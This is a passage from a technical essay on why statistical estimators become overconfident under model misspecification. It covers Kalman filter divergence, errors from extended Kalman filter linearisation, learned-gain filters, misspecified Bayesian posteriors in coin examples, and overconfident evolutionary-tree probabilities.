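The actual variance is 48 times the calculated variance, so the typical error is 6.9 times the calculated standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% intervals contain the true value only 22% of the time. Most of the gap between the actual and calculated error develops quickly.

| Steps after the change | Calculated variance | Actual variance | Coverage of 95% intervals |
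|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.91 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.095 | 2.92 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 3.96 | 24% |
| Long run | 0.095 | 4.57 | 22% |

The filter's estimate is now less accurate than a single raw measurement, which has an error variance of 1. With the correct process noise, the filter would have a gain of 0.62 and an error variance of 0.62. The mismatched filter is inaccurate because it moves its estimate only a tenth of the way toward each measurement, while the true value moves by about 1 at every step.

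Other changes produce the same kind of overconfidence, but they don't all make the filter useless.

| What is true after the change | Calculated variance | Actual variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process noise rises from 0.01 to 1 | 0.095 | 4.57 | 22% |
| Measurement noise rises from 1 to 100 | 0.095 | 5.04 | 21% |
| Each measurement error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one | 0.095 | 0.53 | 59% |
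| Process noise falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 99% |

When the measurement noise rises a hundredfold, coverage is about as bad as in the main example, but the error variance of the filter's estimates is still a twentieth of that of the raw measurements. In the third row, the measurement errors are no larger than before, but they are correlated, so the filter double counts evidence. The recursion above doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent errors. In the last row, the world has become steadier than the model assumes, so the filter is underconfident.

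In the main example, engineers could detect the problem from the innovations. The filter predicts a variance of 1.1 for them, but the actual variance is 6.6. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) can be used to check for this mismatch, but the standard filter equations don't include that check.

Spacecraft engineers had good reason to doubt their noise levels. Nishimura notes that the statistics of sunlight pressure, meteoroid impacts and fuel leaks are hard to determine for a flight to Mars of about 200 days. In one of his examples, a spacecraft flies in a straight line at constant speed while a ground station measures its distance. When the filter started with half the true variance for the speed, the gain was too small early in the flight and the actual error variance overshot. Nishimura considered such optimistic settings especially dangerous. Starting with ten times the true variance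 was also harmful, because the filter was still well short of the best possible accuracy when tracking ended.

Another of his examples uses figures typical of a spacecraft with solar-electric thrusters, whose random accelerations stay correlated for about 1,000 seconds. The accuracy of the speed estimate depended considerably on how long the filter assumed this correlation to last. So an engineer can get the size of the disturbances right and still end up with a bad filter by misjudging how long they stay correlated.

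### Divergence

In the example above, the error levels off because each update removes about a tenth of the old error. The error can grow without limit if the gain falls toward zero. This happens when the filter's model has no process noise, a natural choice for a quantity that an engineer believes to be constant.

Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, explains this with two spacecraft about to meet in orbit. A radar measures how fast they are approaching each other, and the filter assumes that this speed is constant. If the starting variance is $P_0$, the gain at the $m$th measurement is

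$$K_m=\frac{P_0}{mP_0+R}$$

With $P_0=R$, the gain is 1/2 at the first measurement, 1/10 at the ninth and 1/100 at the 99th. This shrinking gain is right for a constant speed, because the estimate becomes an average of all the measurements and a new one should count for very little. But gravity pulls slightly differently on the two craft, so the approach speed can change.

Suppose the speed rises by 2 centimetres per second every second, and the radar takes one reading per second with a standard error of 1 metre per second. If the filter starts with no information, its estimate is the plain average of the readings. This average lags behind the current speed by an amount that grows in proportion to time.

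| Readings | Gain | Calculated standard deviation (m/s) | Lag behind the true speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3.99 |

After ten readings, the lag is small compared with the random error, so the filter appears accurate. From the 35th reading on, the lag alone is larger than half the width of the 95% interval. After 400 readings, the estimate differs from the truth by 80 times the standard deviation that the filter calculates. A new reading shows an error of about 4 metres per second, but the filter corrects its estimate by only 1 centimetre per second.

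A short test can therefore miss the fault. Collecting more data makes the error grow and the calculated variance fall. Hagar called divergence "perhaps the greatest detriment" to the Kalman filter and wrote that it makes the estimates essentially worthless.

The obvious remedy is to assume some process noise even for a quantity that should be constant, which stops the gain from falling to zero. With $Q=0.01$, the gain in this example settles at 0.095 and the lag at 0.19 metres per second. Adding the square of the lag to the variance of the random error gives a mean squared error of 0.086. This is slightly below the variance of 0.095 that the filter calculates, so the filter is now a little underconfident. The drawback is that if the speed really were constant, the error variance would never fall below 0.05, while the original filter would keep improving.

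Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that increasing the assumed process noise doesn't always stop the errors from growing without limit. For example, suppose a filter estimates an object's position and assumes that the object only drifts at random, when it actually accelerates steadily. With any fixed gain $K$, the lag approaches $(1-K)/K$ times the distance the object moves per step. That distance keeps increasing, so more process noise only slows the growth of the error. To stop the growth, the filter also needs to estimate the object's speed and acceleration.

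Fitzgerald distinguished "true" divergence, in which the error grows without bound, from "apparent" divergence, in which the error levels off but at a much higher value than the filter calculates, as in the example with a variance of 4.57. Apparent divergence can be harder to spot, because the estimate never becomes absurd. Fitzgerald also considered numerical inaccuracies as a cause of divergence, so a filter can diverge even when its model is right.

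### How nonlinear filters create false information

So far, each measurement has been the true value plus noise. But many sensors measure a nonlinear function of the state, such as the distance or direction to a landmark. The usual solution is the extended Kalman filter, which replaces this function with its tangent line at the current estimate and then applies the ordinary equations.

Measurements now affect the variance, since they move the estimate and therefore change the slope of the line. But a measurement still doesn't raise the variance just because it is surprising, and the changes in slope can make the variance too small even when all the assumed noise levels are correct.

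Suppose a robot measures its distance from a beacon with a sensor accurate to 0.1 metres. The filter estimates that the robot is 10 metres east of the beacon, with a standard deviation of 3 metres in each direction. The robot is actually 10 metres east and 3 metres north, so the estimate is off by one standard deviation, which is ordinary. The true distance is $\sqrt{10^2+3^2}$, or 10.44 metres.

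At the estimated position, a small move north or south barely changes the distance, so the filter's straight-line approximation ignores that change and treats the whole extra 0.44 metres as east-west error. If the sensor reads the distance exactly, the filter moves its estimate to 10.44 metres east, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The robot is actually 10 metres east, so the new error is 4.4 standard deviations. The approximation fails because the filter was uncertain enough for the curvature to matter and the sensor was precise enough to reveal it. Engineers preparing for Space Shuttle flights in the early 1970s dealt with the same combination of large errors and precise measurements, which makes the calculated variance fall faster than the actual error.

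The problem is more persistent for a robot that maps unknown surroundings, which has to estimate its own position from landmarks and the landmarks' positions from its own. Suppose the robot stands still at a known position but knows its compass heading only to within a standard deviation of 10 degrees. It sees a landmark 10 metres away and repeatedly measures the distance to it and its angle from straight ahead. The robot cannot determine its heading from these readings, however many it takes, because rotating the robot and the landmark together around the robot's position would leave every reading the same. A correct filter would therefore keep the standard deviation of the heading at 10 degrees.

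An extended Kalman filter can use distance readings to reduce its uncertainty about a landmark's direction, even though they carry no information about direction. Each reading places the landmark on a circle around the robot, but the filter replaces the circle with a straight line that touches it at the landmark's estimated position. Suppose the robot takes 50 distance readings, each accurate to 0.1 metres. Together they fix the line's distance from the robot to within 1.4 centimetres. Noisy angle readings then shift the landmark's estimated direction by one degree, so another 50 distance readings give a second line, at an angle of one degree to the first.

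Two lines that aren't parallel cross at a point, and the filter's equations treat this crossing as a measurement of where the landmark lies along the circle. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1.4^2+1.4^2}\ \text{cm}}{\sin 1^\circ}\approx 1.15\ \text{m}$$

The original uncertainty in this direction was 10 degrees, or 1.75 metres at a distance of 10 metres. Combining the two gives 0.96 metres, or 5.5 degrees. Because the angle readings tie the robot's heading to the landmark's direction, the calculated standard deviation of the heading also falls from 10 to about 5.5 degrees, even though the readings contained no information about the heading.

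A better sensor makes the overconfidence worse. If the distance readings had half the error, the calculated standard deviation would fall to about 3.1 degrees. The overconfidence also affects later estimates. If the robot drives 100 metres in a straight line, the heading error gives its sideways position a standard deviation of about 17 metres, but the filter calculates less than 10. When a satellite fix then arrives, the filter gives it too little weight.

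The false information comes entirely from changing the point at which the filter computes the slope. If it computed every slope at the first estimate, all the lines would be parallel and would never cross. But as Hagar notes, a straight-line approximation around a fixed reference can also cause divergence if the true state is far from that reference, and engineers introduced the extended filter partly to reduce this risk. Updating the slope makes the approximation more accurate at each step but can make the steps inconsistent with each other.

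### Can the right noise setting restore a correct variance?

*Linear theory for filtering nonlinear multiscale systems with model error* (Berry and Harlim, 2013) shows that adjusting an overconfident filter's noise settings until the calculated variance is right isn't enough to fix the filter.

They consider a slow quantity that the filter estimates and a fast one that influences it but doesn't appear in the filter's model. This is common in weather and climate models, which can't represent every small, fast process. In the linear case, the simplified model of the slow quantity $x$ is

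$$dx=a\,x\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

where $a$ is a negative number that sets how strongly $x$ returns to its average of zero, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. Berry and Harlim proved that infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $\sigma$ make the calculated variance agree with that of a filter that has the perfect model. But most of these pairs give poor estimates. The calculated variance is then the correct one for the perfect filter, and too small for the filter that is actually running.

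In one of their test systems, if the fast variable is about ten times as fast as the slow one, their formulas give $a=-2.2$ and $\sigma^2=2.6$ as the best settings. With these settings and continuous measurements at a noise level of 0.5, the filter calculates an error variance of 0.48, which is close to the actual one. If $a$ is instead set to zero and $\sigma^2$ to 0.47, the calculated variance is still 0.48, but the actual error variance is 0.65. This is worse than the 0.59 that would result from always guessing zero without using any measurements.

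Berry and Harlim also proved that exactly one pair gives both the best estimates and a correct variance, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the ratio between the fast and slow time scales. In a simulation of 100,000 updates, they compared three simplified filters with the perfect one. Only the filter with this pair matched it in both error and variance. A version that added noise to represent the fast variable but left $a$ unchanged underestimated its error.

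The best pair is also the one that reproduces the slow variable's long-run variance and its correlation time, which measures how long its past values remain informative. An engineer can therefore find the settings from a long record of the true signal, without running the filter. This method relies on the signal being stationary. If the fast variable's own noise becomes ten times as strong after the record ends, the best value of $\sigma^2$ in the example rises from 2.6 to 4.4, but the filter keeps using 2.6.

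Without a record of the true values, one can judge the noise settings only from the innovations, which can be ambiguous. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which badly wrong noise settings produce the expected average normalized innovation squared (NIS).

A correct variance doesn't guarantee a useful filter, since the variance would also be correct for a filter that always reported the long-run average and the long-run variance. Berry and Harlim therefore treat agreement between calculated and actual variance as necessary but not sufficient for a good filter.

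In nonlinear systems, the form of the noise can matter more than its size. Berry and Harlim tested a system in which the force that pulls the slow variable back to its average varies at random and sometimes disappears. The variable then moves away from its average in a burst. The table gives the results over 20,000 updates in the harder of their two test conditions. The last column is the average squared error divided by the calculated variance. This ratio is 1 when the variance is correct and higher when the filter is overconfident.

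| Filter | Typical error | Squared error ÷ calculated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, including the fast variables | 2.29 | 11.5 |
| Fast variables left out | 10.53 | 12,200 |
| Constant noise added in their place | 9.54 | 107 |
| Noise that grows with the state, simpler formula | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Noise that grows with the state, refined formula | 2.02 | 3.4 |
| No filter (raw measurements) | 5.26 | |

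Adding constant noise cut the overconfidence by a factor of more than 100, but the errors were still nearly twice those of the raw measurements. Noise that grows with the size of the state worked better. It adds a term proportional to the square of the current estimate to the variance equation, so the data affect the calculated variance, which rises when measurements show that a burst has begun. But the designers had to know in advance that errors grow during bursts, and the variance might still not reflect a different kind of change.

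Even the filter with the full model had errors about 3.4 times as large as it calculated. Its equations were right, but like the other filters, it approximated the posterior with a bell curve, which is inaccurate for a system with sudden bursts. The filter with the refined formula had slightly smaller errors than the one with the full model, so in a nonlinear filter the approximation can matter as much as the choice of model.

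Berry and Harlim also compared ways of fitting the simplified model on Lorenz-96, a standard toy model of the atmosphere. The filter's estimates were accurate when they fitted the parameters while it was running. When they instead fitted the parameters by linear regression on training data, without the filter, its estimates were worse than the raw observations, and it could even diverge when the observations covered only some of the slow variables. They caution that this doesn't show that fitting in advance is always worse. They recommend estimating all the parameters together, because changing one changes the best value of the others.

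### Filters that learn the gain

A recent approach avoids noise settings by training a neural network to choose the gain, the fraction of the innovation used to correct the predicted state. KalmanNet, the best-known example, still predicts the state from a model. Its training minimises the squared error of the estimates, using recorded measurements together with the true states, but doesn't check whether the variance is correct. The estimates can therefore become more accurate without having a reliable margin of error.

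The noise levels still matter, because the network learns a gain that suits the noise in its training data. In *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested KalmanNet, which replaces the gain formula with a network, against an ordinary Kalman filter. In one experiment, the filters tracked a moving object for 100 steps, and the process noise jumped at a random time. Neither filter had any information about the change. With a measurement noise variance of 1, KalmanNet's mean squared error in position was 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary filter. When the variance was 10, KalmanNet's error was 232 and the ordinary filter's was 25.

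Zhang and colleagues propose adding a second network to KalmanNet that uses the sizes of recent innovations to score how unreliable the filter has become. If the score passes a threshold, the system adjusts KalmanNet's parameters to reduce the squared innovation, with a larger adjustment for a higher score. They compared this with a version of KalmanNet that adjusts itself at every step, using a chaotic system, the Lorenz attractor. The table gives mean squared errors, converted from decibels, after an unannounced change in the process noise.

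| Filter | Measurement noise variance 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 19 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| KalmanNet, no adjustment | 33 | 11 | 0.31 |
| KalmanNet, adjusted at every step | 5.3 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| KalmanNet, adjusted when the score is high | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Both adjusting versions did much better than the fixed ones, which supports the view that the innovations contain information that a fixed filter could use but doesn't. Adjusting only when the score was high gave half the error of adjusting constantly. In the simpler tracking problem, constant adjustment sometimes increased the error. With a measurement noise variance of 1, its error after the jump in process noise was 0.49, compared with 0.29 for KalmanNet without adjustment and 0.13 for the version that adjusted only when the score was high.

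These results measure the accuracy of the estimates rather than the coverage of any intervals. A filter could become more accurate after a change and still be overconfident. Zhang and colleagues also trained the second network on the same type of change as in the test, though with different data and change times, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have against an unforeseen shift. They note that it may respond late, or not at all, to a drift much slower than the window of innovations it uses. Large changes in the system's behavior would probably require a further method to identify the new dynamics, since the innovations depend on the filter's own predictions and are hard to interpret when the filter's model is badly wrong.

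## Why does more data not make a wrong model doubt itself?

The Kalman filters in the last section couldn't correct their variance because an engineer had fixed the noise levels beforehand. Other models learn their settings from data, but even many observations may not reveal that such a model fits badly, because Bayes' theorem lowers the probability of a hypothesis only if another hypothesis in the model fits better.

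### No place for "none of these"

For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and data $x$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H_1\mid x)=\frac{P(H_1)\,P(x\mid H_1)}{P(H_1)\,P(x\mid H_1)+P(H_2)\,P(x\mid H_2)}$$

The posterior probabilities of the two hypotheses always add up to 1. If the data are a million times less probable than expected under both hypotheses, the factor of a million appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. The posterior therefore measures how well each hypothesis fits compared with the other, but not whether either fits well.

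Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin. The model contains only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

$$\text{posterior odds}=1.5^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

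Suspecting that a coin is biased, a model considers only two hypotheses, a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, and starts with them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 506 heads and 494 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds favor the 60% hypothesis by $1.5^{12}$, or about 130 to 1, which is a probability above 99%. In 72.8% of experiments with 1,000 tosses, one of the two wrong hypotheses gets a posterior above 99%, and it is equally likely to be either one. Yang and Zhu's calculations show that this becomes more common with more tosses.

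| Tosses | Experiments in which a wrong hypothesis exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

The posterior depends on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which tends to grow with more tosses even as the share of heads approaches one half. The standard deviation of this difference is about 32 after 1,000 tosses and 1,000 after a million.

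A model can become certain faster when its hypotheses are further from the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) has a similar example in which the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so 502 heads and 498 tails are enough for odds of 256 to 1.

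The data contain evidence against both hypotheses. Suppose the coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 flips. The model gives odds of 11 million to 1 in favor of 60% heads over 40%. But a coin with a 60% chance of heads would be expected to land heads 600 times, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so 520 is more than five standard deviations too low. If the model had included a fair coin with the same prior, the fair coin would now be 220,000 times as probable as the 60% hypothesis.

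### What the theorems prove

As data accumulate, the posterior gathers around whichever hypothesis in the model is closest to the truth, even if the closest one is far away. "Closest" here refers to relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution of an observation $y$ and $q$ is the one that a hypothesis predicts, the relative entropy is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

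The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to a hypothesis is the average amount that each observation adds to the log odds of the truth over the hypothesis. It is zero if the hypothesis is right. For a fair coin, it is 0.0204 whether the hypothesis gives heads a 40% or a 60% chance.

If two hypotheses have relative entropies $D_1$ and $D_2$ and equal priors, then after $n$ independent observations

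$$\log\frac{P(H_1\mid x)}{P(H_2\mid x)}=n\,(D_2-D_1)+\text{a random term of typical size proportional to }\sqrt n$$

If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, the first term eventually outgrows the second and the posterior favors the closer hypothesis. If both are equally far from the truth, only the second, random term is left, and it moves further from zero as $n$ grows.

The posterior can take many tosses to concentrate on the closer hypothesis. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% hypothesis with 42%, whose relative entropy from a fair coin is only 0.0130. After 1,000 tosses, the first term favors 42% by 7.4, but the random term has a standard deviation of 11.5, so the worse hypothesis, 60%, gets a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of experiments. That share stays above 1% until the number of tosses passes 11,611.

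Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a particular set of parameter values. That set can contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and showed that the posterior concentrates near the points that minimise relative entropy.

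These theorems guarantee only the best hypothesis the model includes, which may still be a bad one. Suppose a thermometer always reads 2 °C too high and also has a random error of 1 °C, but the model includes only the random error. After 10,000 readings of the same temperature, the model's 95% interval extends 0.02 °C either side of a value that is 2 °C too high.

Even when the posterior is centred in the right place, its width can be wrong. A credible interval is an interval that contains a given share of the posterior, say 95%. When the model is correct, such intervals have about 95% coverage in large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this generally fails when the model is wrong, even if one only asks the interval to cover the closest value in the model. For a single parameter $\theta$ with closest value $\theta^*$,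 their result gives

$$\text{posterior variance}\approx\frac{1}{nV},\qquad \text{actual variance of the estimate}\approx\frac{J}{nV^2}$$

Here $V$ is the curvature of the relative entropy at $\theta^*$, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse away from that point. $J$ is the variance, across observations, of the slope of the log probability at $\theta^*$. The actual variance is $J/V$ times the posterior variance, and this ratio is 1 when the model is correct.

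In one example, a model assumes that measurements have a variance of 1, but the true variance is $\sigma^2$, so $V=1$ and $J=\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 3, the 95% interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. Coverage stays at 49% whether there are 100 readings or 100 million, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

The same mistake can make a model too sure of a yes/no question. Yang and Zhu consider a fair balance and two false hypotheses: it reads too low by some unknown amount, or it reads too high by some unknown amount. If the model assumes the correct standard deviation for the random errors, each hypothesis's posterior probability in a large sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one of the two exceeds 99% in 2% of experiments. If the assumed standard deviation is a third of the true one, one of the two exceeds 99% in 44%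 of experiments.

### Hidden Markov models and the need for stability

Observations from a hidden Markov model aren't independent, so these calculations don't carry over directly. Douc and Moulines (2012), in *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimation in misspecified hidden Markov models*, proved a similar result for maximum likelihood, a method that chooses the parameters under which the observed record is most probable. They define the long-run fit of a setting $\theta$ as

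$$\ell(\theta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\log p_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Under these conditions, the fitted parameters converge to the set of values that maximise $\ell(\theta)$ and so minimise the relative entropy per time step. The result covers models with finitely many hidden states and the linear models behind Kalman filters.

More data improves only the fitted parameters. A hidden Markov model can have the best available transition and emission tables and still give badly calibrated probabilities for the current hidden state, as happens in speech recognisers when the audio frames are dependent.

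The proof also requires observations that are stationary and ergodic. Ergodic means that averages over one long enough record match the averages of the process as a whole. A distribution shift breaks this requirement, and then there may be no single best setting to converge to. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time for 1,000 tosses and 70% of the time for the next 1,000. A model with one fixed frequency estimates 50%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 52%. That interval excludes both the old frequency and the new one, even though the next toss has a 70% chance of landing heads.

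A long stable record also makes the posterior slower to respond to a change. In the earlier model with hypotheses of 40% and 60%, suppose the coin lands heads 40% of the time for 1,000 tosses. With 400 heads and 600 tails, the odds in favor of 40% are about $10^{35}$ to 1. The coin is then replaced with one that lands heads 60% of the time. After 900 tosses of the new coin, with 540 heads and 360 tails, the odds are still 3,300 to 1 in favor of 40%. It takes 1,000 new tosses to bring the odds back to even, and it would take 10,000 if the coin had been replaced after 10,000 tosses.

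### Conclusions that change with the sample

Researchers often use posteriors to choose between scientific models, none of which is exactly true. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) uses the bootstrap to test how stable these choices are. The bootstrap creates artificial data sets by drawing at random from the real one. If a posterior of 99% is justified, most of these data sets should support the same model.

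Oelrich and colleagues first examined a comparison by Smets and Wouters of nine versions of a model of the economy. On the original data, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99, though Smets and Wouters continued with the basic version, which had only 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial data sets, using blocks of the time series to preserve some of the dependence over time. In 35% of them, some version had a posterior probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across the data sets.

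The second case used brain scans of 25 people to find out where the signal from heard speech enters a network of three regions. The original analysis gave one region a posterior probability of 1.00. Resampling the people usually gave strong evidence for that region, sometimes gave equally strong evidence for another, and rarely gave weak evidence. Resampling only approximates the effect of collecting new data, but it shows that the near-certainty depended on which people or periods were in the sample.

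To explain such swings, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log likelihood ratio between two regression models. When both models assume the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the true one is $\sigma_*^2$, it is

$$\text{Var}(\log LR)=r\,\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{r^2}{2}\,d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term contains the squared distance between the two models' best possible predictions, summed over all data points. In the second term, $d$ measures how much of the models' flexibility is not shared. The ratio $r$ makes both terms larger if the models assume too little noise.

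For example, suppose the best predictions of two models differ by one assumed standard deviation at each of 100 data points. If the assumed noise level is correct, the first term alone gives the log likelihood ratio a standard deviation of 10, so sampling variation typically multiplies or divides the odds by about 22,000. If the true noise variance is four times the assumed one, the standard deviation doubles to 20 and the typical factor is nearly 500 million.

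The formula doesn't include the models' distance from the truth. But Oelrich and colleagues note that two models that are both close to the truth can't be far from each other, so more extreme swings are possible when the models are very wrong. They also explain why a continuous range of hypotheses is safer than a few separate ones. If the coin model allowed every frequency between 0 and 1, its posterior would settle near 50%.

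### Evolutionary trees

Biologists infer how species are related by lining up their DNA and comparing it position by position. The usual models treat each position, or site, as an independent observation and each possible family tree as a separate hypothesis, so the hypotheses don't form a continuous range.

Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees often produce probabilities near 100%. Yang and Zhu report that the first such calculation, on 739 sites from five species of great apes, gave its best tree a posterior of 0.9999. Biologists now commonly print the probability of a branch only when it is below 100%, because most are 100%. Some of these figures must be wrong, since the same data can strongly support conflicting trees under different models of evolution.

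Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species whose lineages all split at the same moment. They compared the three trees in which the lineages split in pairs, all of which were wrong. The simulated sites evolved at different rates, but the model assumed one rate for all sites. As the sequences got longer, the share of data sets in which one wrong tree had a posterior above 99% rose from 7.9% to 97.0%.

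In a second simulation, one of the three trees was correct but the splits were close together in time. The model again did not account for the differences in rate.

| Sites | Correct tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made the analysis four times as likely to give near-certain support to a wrong tree. The problem disappeared with a million sites, as the theorems predict when one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others. But a biologist with 10,000 sites can't tell from the posterior that the sample is still too small.

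Dependence between sites could also make the posteriors too extreme, because a model that treats the sites as independent counts the same evidence twice. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause. Dependence should have the most effect in protein-coding genes, where sites interact, but the posteriors tend to be more extreme in non-coding DNA. That comparison is hard to interpret because non-coding DNA also changes faster and so can contain more information. The simulations are better evidence because they produced the effect with independent sites. Dependence therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it could add to it in real data.

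The bootstrap gives a second measure of support, the share of resampled data sets that lead to the same tree. It reacts less strongly than the posterior to chance differences. In the coin example with 520 heads, about 90% of resampled data sets would favor the 60% hypothesis, while its posterior is above 99.99999%. *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) reports the same contrast in real proteins. In 21 data sets, posteriors reached 100% for groupings with bootstrap support of only about 80%.

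This doesn't prove that the posteriors were too high, because nobody knows the true trees and the bootstrap is also biased. In simulated data, posteriors were only somewhat higher than bootstrap support and didn't cluster at 100%. Mar and colleagues also found that the Bayesian method was fairly good at finding the right tree under a wrong model of protein change, although a method that usually finds the right tree can still be too certain of it.

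In *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009) found overconfidence even with the correct model of DNA change. They simulated four lineages that split at the same time, two of which had changed much more than the others. The Bayesian method paired the two fast-changing lineages in over 70% of data sets of moderate length, although the data favored no pairing. Maximum likelihood chose each of the three possible trees equally often. When the sites evolved in more complicated ways, the posterior probability of the wrong tree approached 1 as the amount of data grew.

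They traced this to how the Bayesian method handles the unknown amount of change on each branch. It averages over many possible amounts, weighted by a prior, while maximum likelihood estimates a single value. So the extreme probabilities in published trees probably have several causes, and correcting the model of DNA change might not remove all of them.

Bootstrap support isn't a safe replacement for the posterior either. If a thermometer reads 2 °C too high, every resample of its readings will have the same error. *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* (Chen, Kenney and colleagues, 2019) warns that a wrong model and a large data set can produce strong bootstrap support for a biased conclusion.

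### Can a Bayesian expect to be overconfident?

Bayes' theorem does guarantee calibration in one sense. Take any statement $A$, and let $q$ be a probability that someone might give it after seeing the data. By that person's own present probabilities,

$$P(A\mid\text{the posterior of }A\text{ will be }q)=q$$

If a data set leads to a posterior of $q$ for $A$, then $A$ has probability $q$ given that data set. The average probability of $A$ over all such data sets is therefore also $q$, so someone who follows Bayes' theorem must expect their future probabilities to be calibrated.

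The guarantee averages over the data that the person's own model would generate. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. They should expect 1,000 tosses to give one of these hypotheses a posterior above 99% in all but about one experiment in a billion, and that hypothesis to be correct at least 99% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, the posterior still exceeds 99% in 73% of experiments, and the favored hypothesis is always wrong.

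Software developers use the same guarantee as a test. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data, run the analysis, and check whether its intervals contain the drawn parameters as often as they should. King (2026), in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, ran a version that starts from the posterior for real data, so that it tests the software under conditions like those in which people use it. The dating software BEAST 2 gave well-calibrated results on both data sets, one of Indo-European vocabulary with 1,336 sets of related words and the other of horsefly DNA.

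It did so even though the model was wrong. King compared the trees inferred from the data with trees that the fitted model would generate, and found slight mismatches for both data sets. These findings are compatible because King set out to test the software's calculations, and the simulated data came from the same model used to analyse them. The two-hypothesis coin model would also pass such a test.

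The test also shows that well-calibrated estimates can be uninformative. King simulated extra vocabulary on language trees between 6,000 and 13,000 years old, but the software always estimated an age of around 8,000 years when it analysed this vocabulary together with the real data. The intervals were calibrated because they stayed as wide as before, much as a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days.

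The guarantee requires Bayesians to be sure in advance that they will be calibrated, which may seem immodest. Yang and Zhu describe one possible defence, which is to accept whatever posterior the method produces and blame any absurd result on the user for leaving out the true model. This is logically correct. If the coin must land heads either 40% or 60% of the time, 520 heads in 1,000 tosses do justify near-certainty in 60%. But a biologist who reads that an evolutionary tree has a probability of 100% wants to know whether it is the right tree, and after three decades of work on models of DNA change, nobody can supply the true model. Yang and Zhu add that a good method of inference shouldn't be extremely sensitive to the assumed model.

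A Bayesian could reserve some probability for other hypotheses, and a small amount can be enough. If the coin model gives a fair coin a prior of 1 in 1,000, then after 520 heads the posterior odds are 440 to 1 for the fair coin over the 60% coin. However, this works only for alternatives that someone has thought of. Updating the probability of "something else" requires the probability of the data under that hypothesis, which one can't calculate without saying what the something else is.

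The enlarged model also makes assumptions, including that the tosses are independent. Suppose it gives equal prior probabilities to 40%, 50% and 60% heads, and the coin lands heads half the time in the long run, but each toss has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. Heads and tails then come in long streaks, and the standard deviation of the number of heads in 1,000 tosses is about three times what the model assumes for a fair coin. In about 19% of such experiments, the model assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two biased hypotheses. With independent tosses, it would do so in about one experiment in 10,000.

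The alternative is to check, separately from the posterior, whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. This gives up the idea that Bayes' theorem alone should govern every change of opinion, since someone may reject all their hypotheses without having another to replace them. Rejecting them all seems the right response to 520 heads in the coin example.

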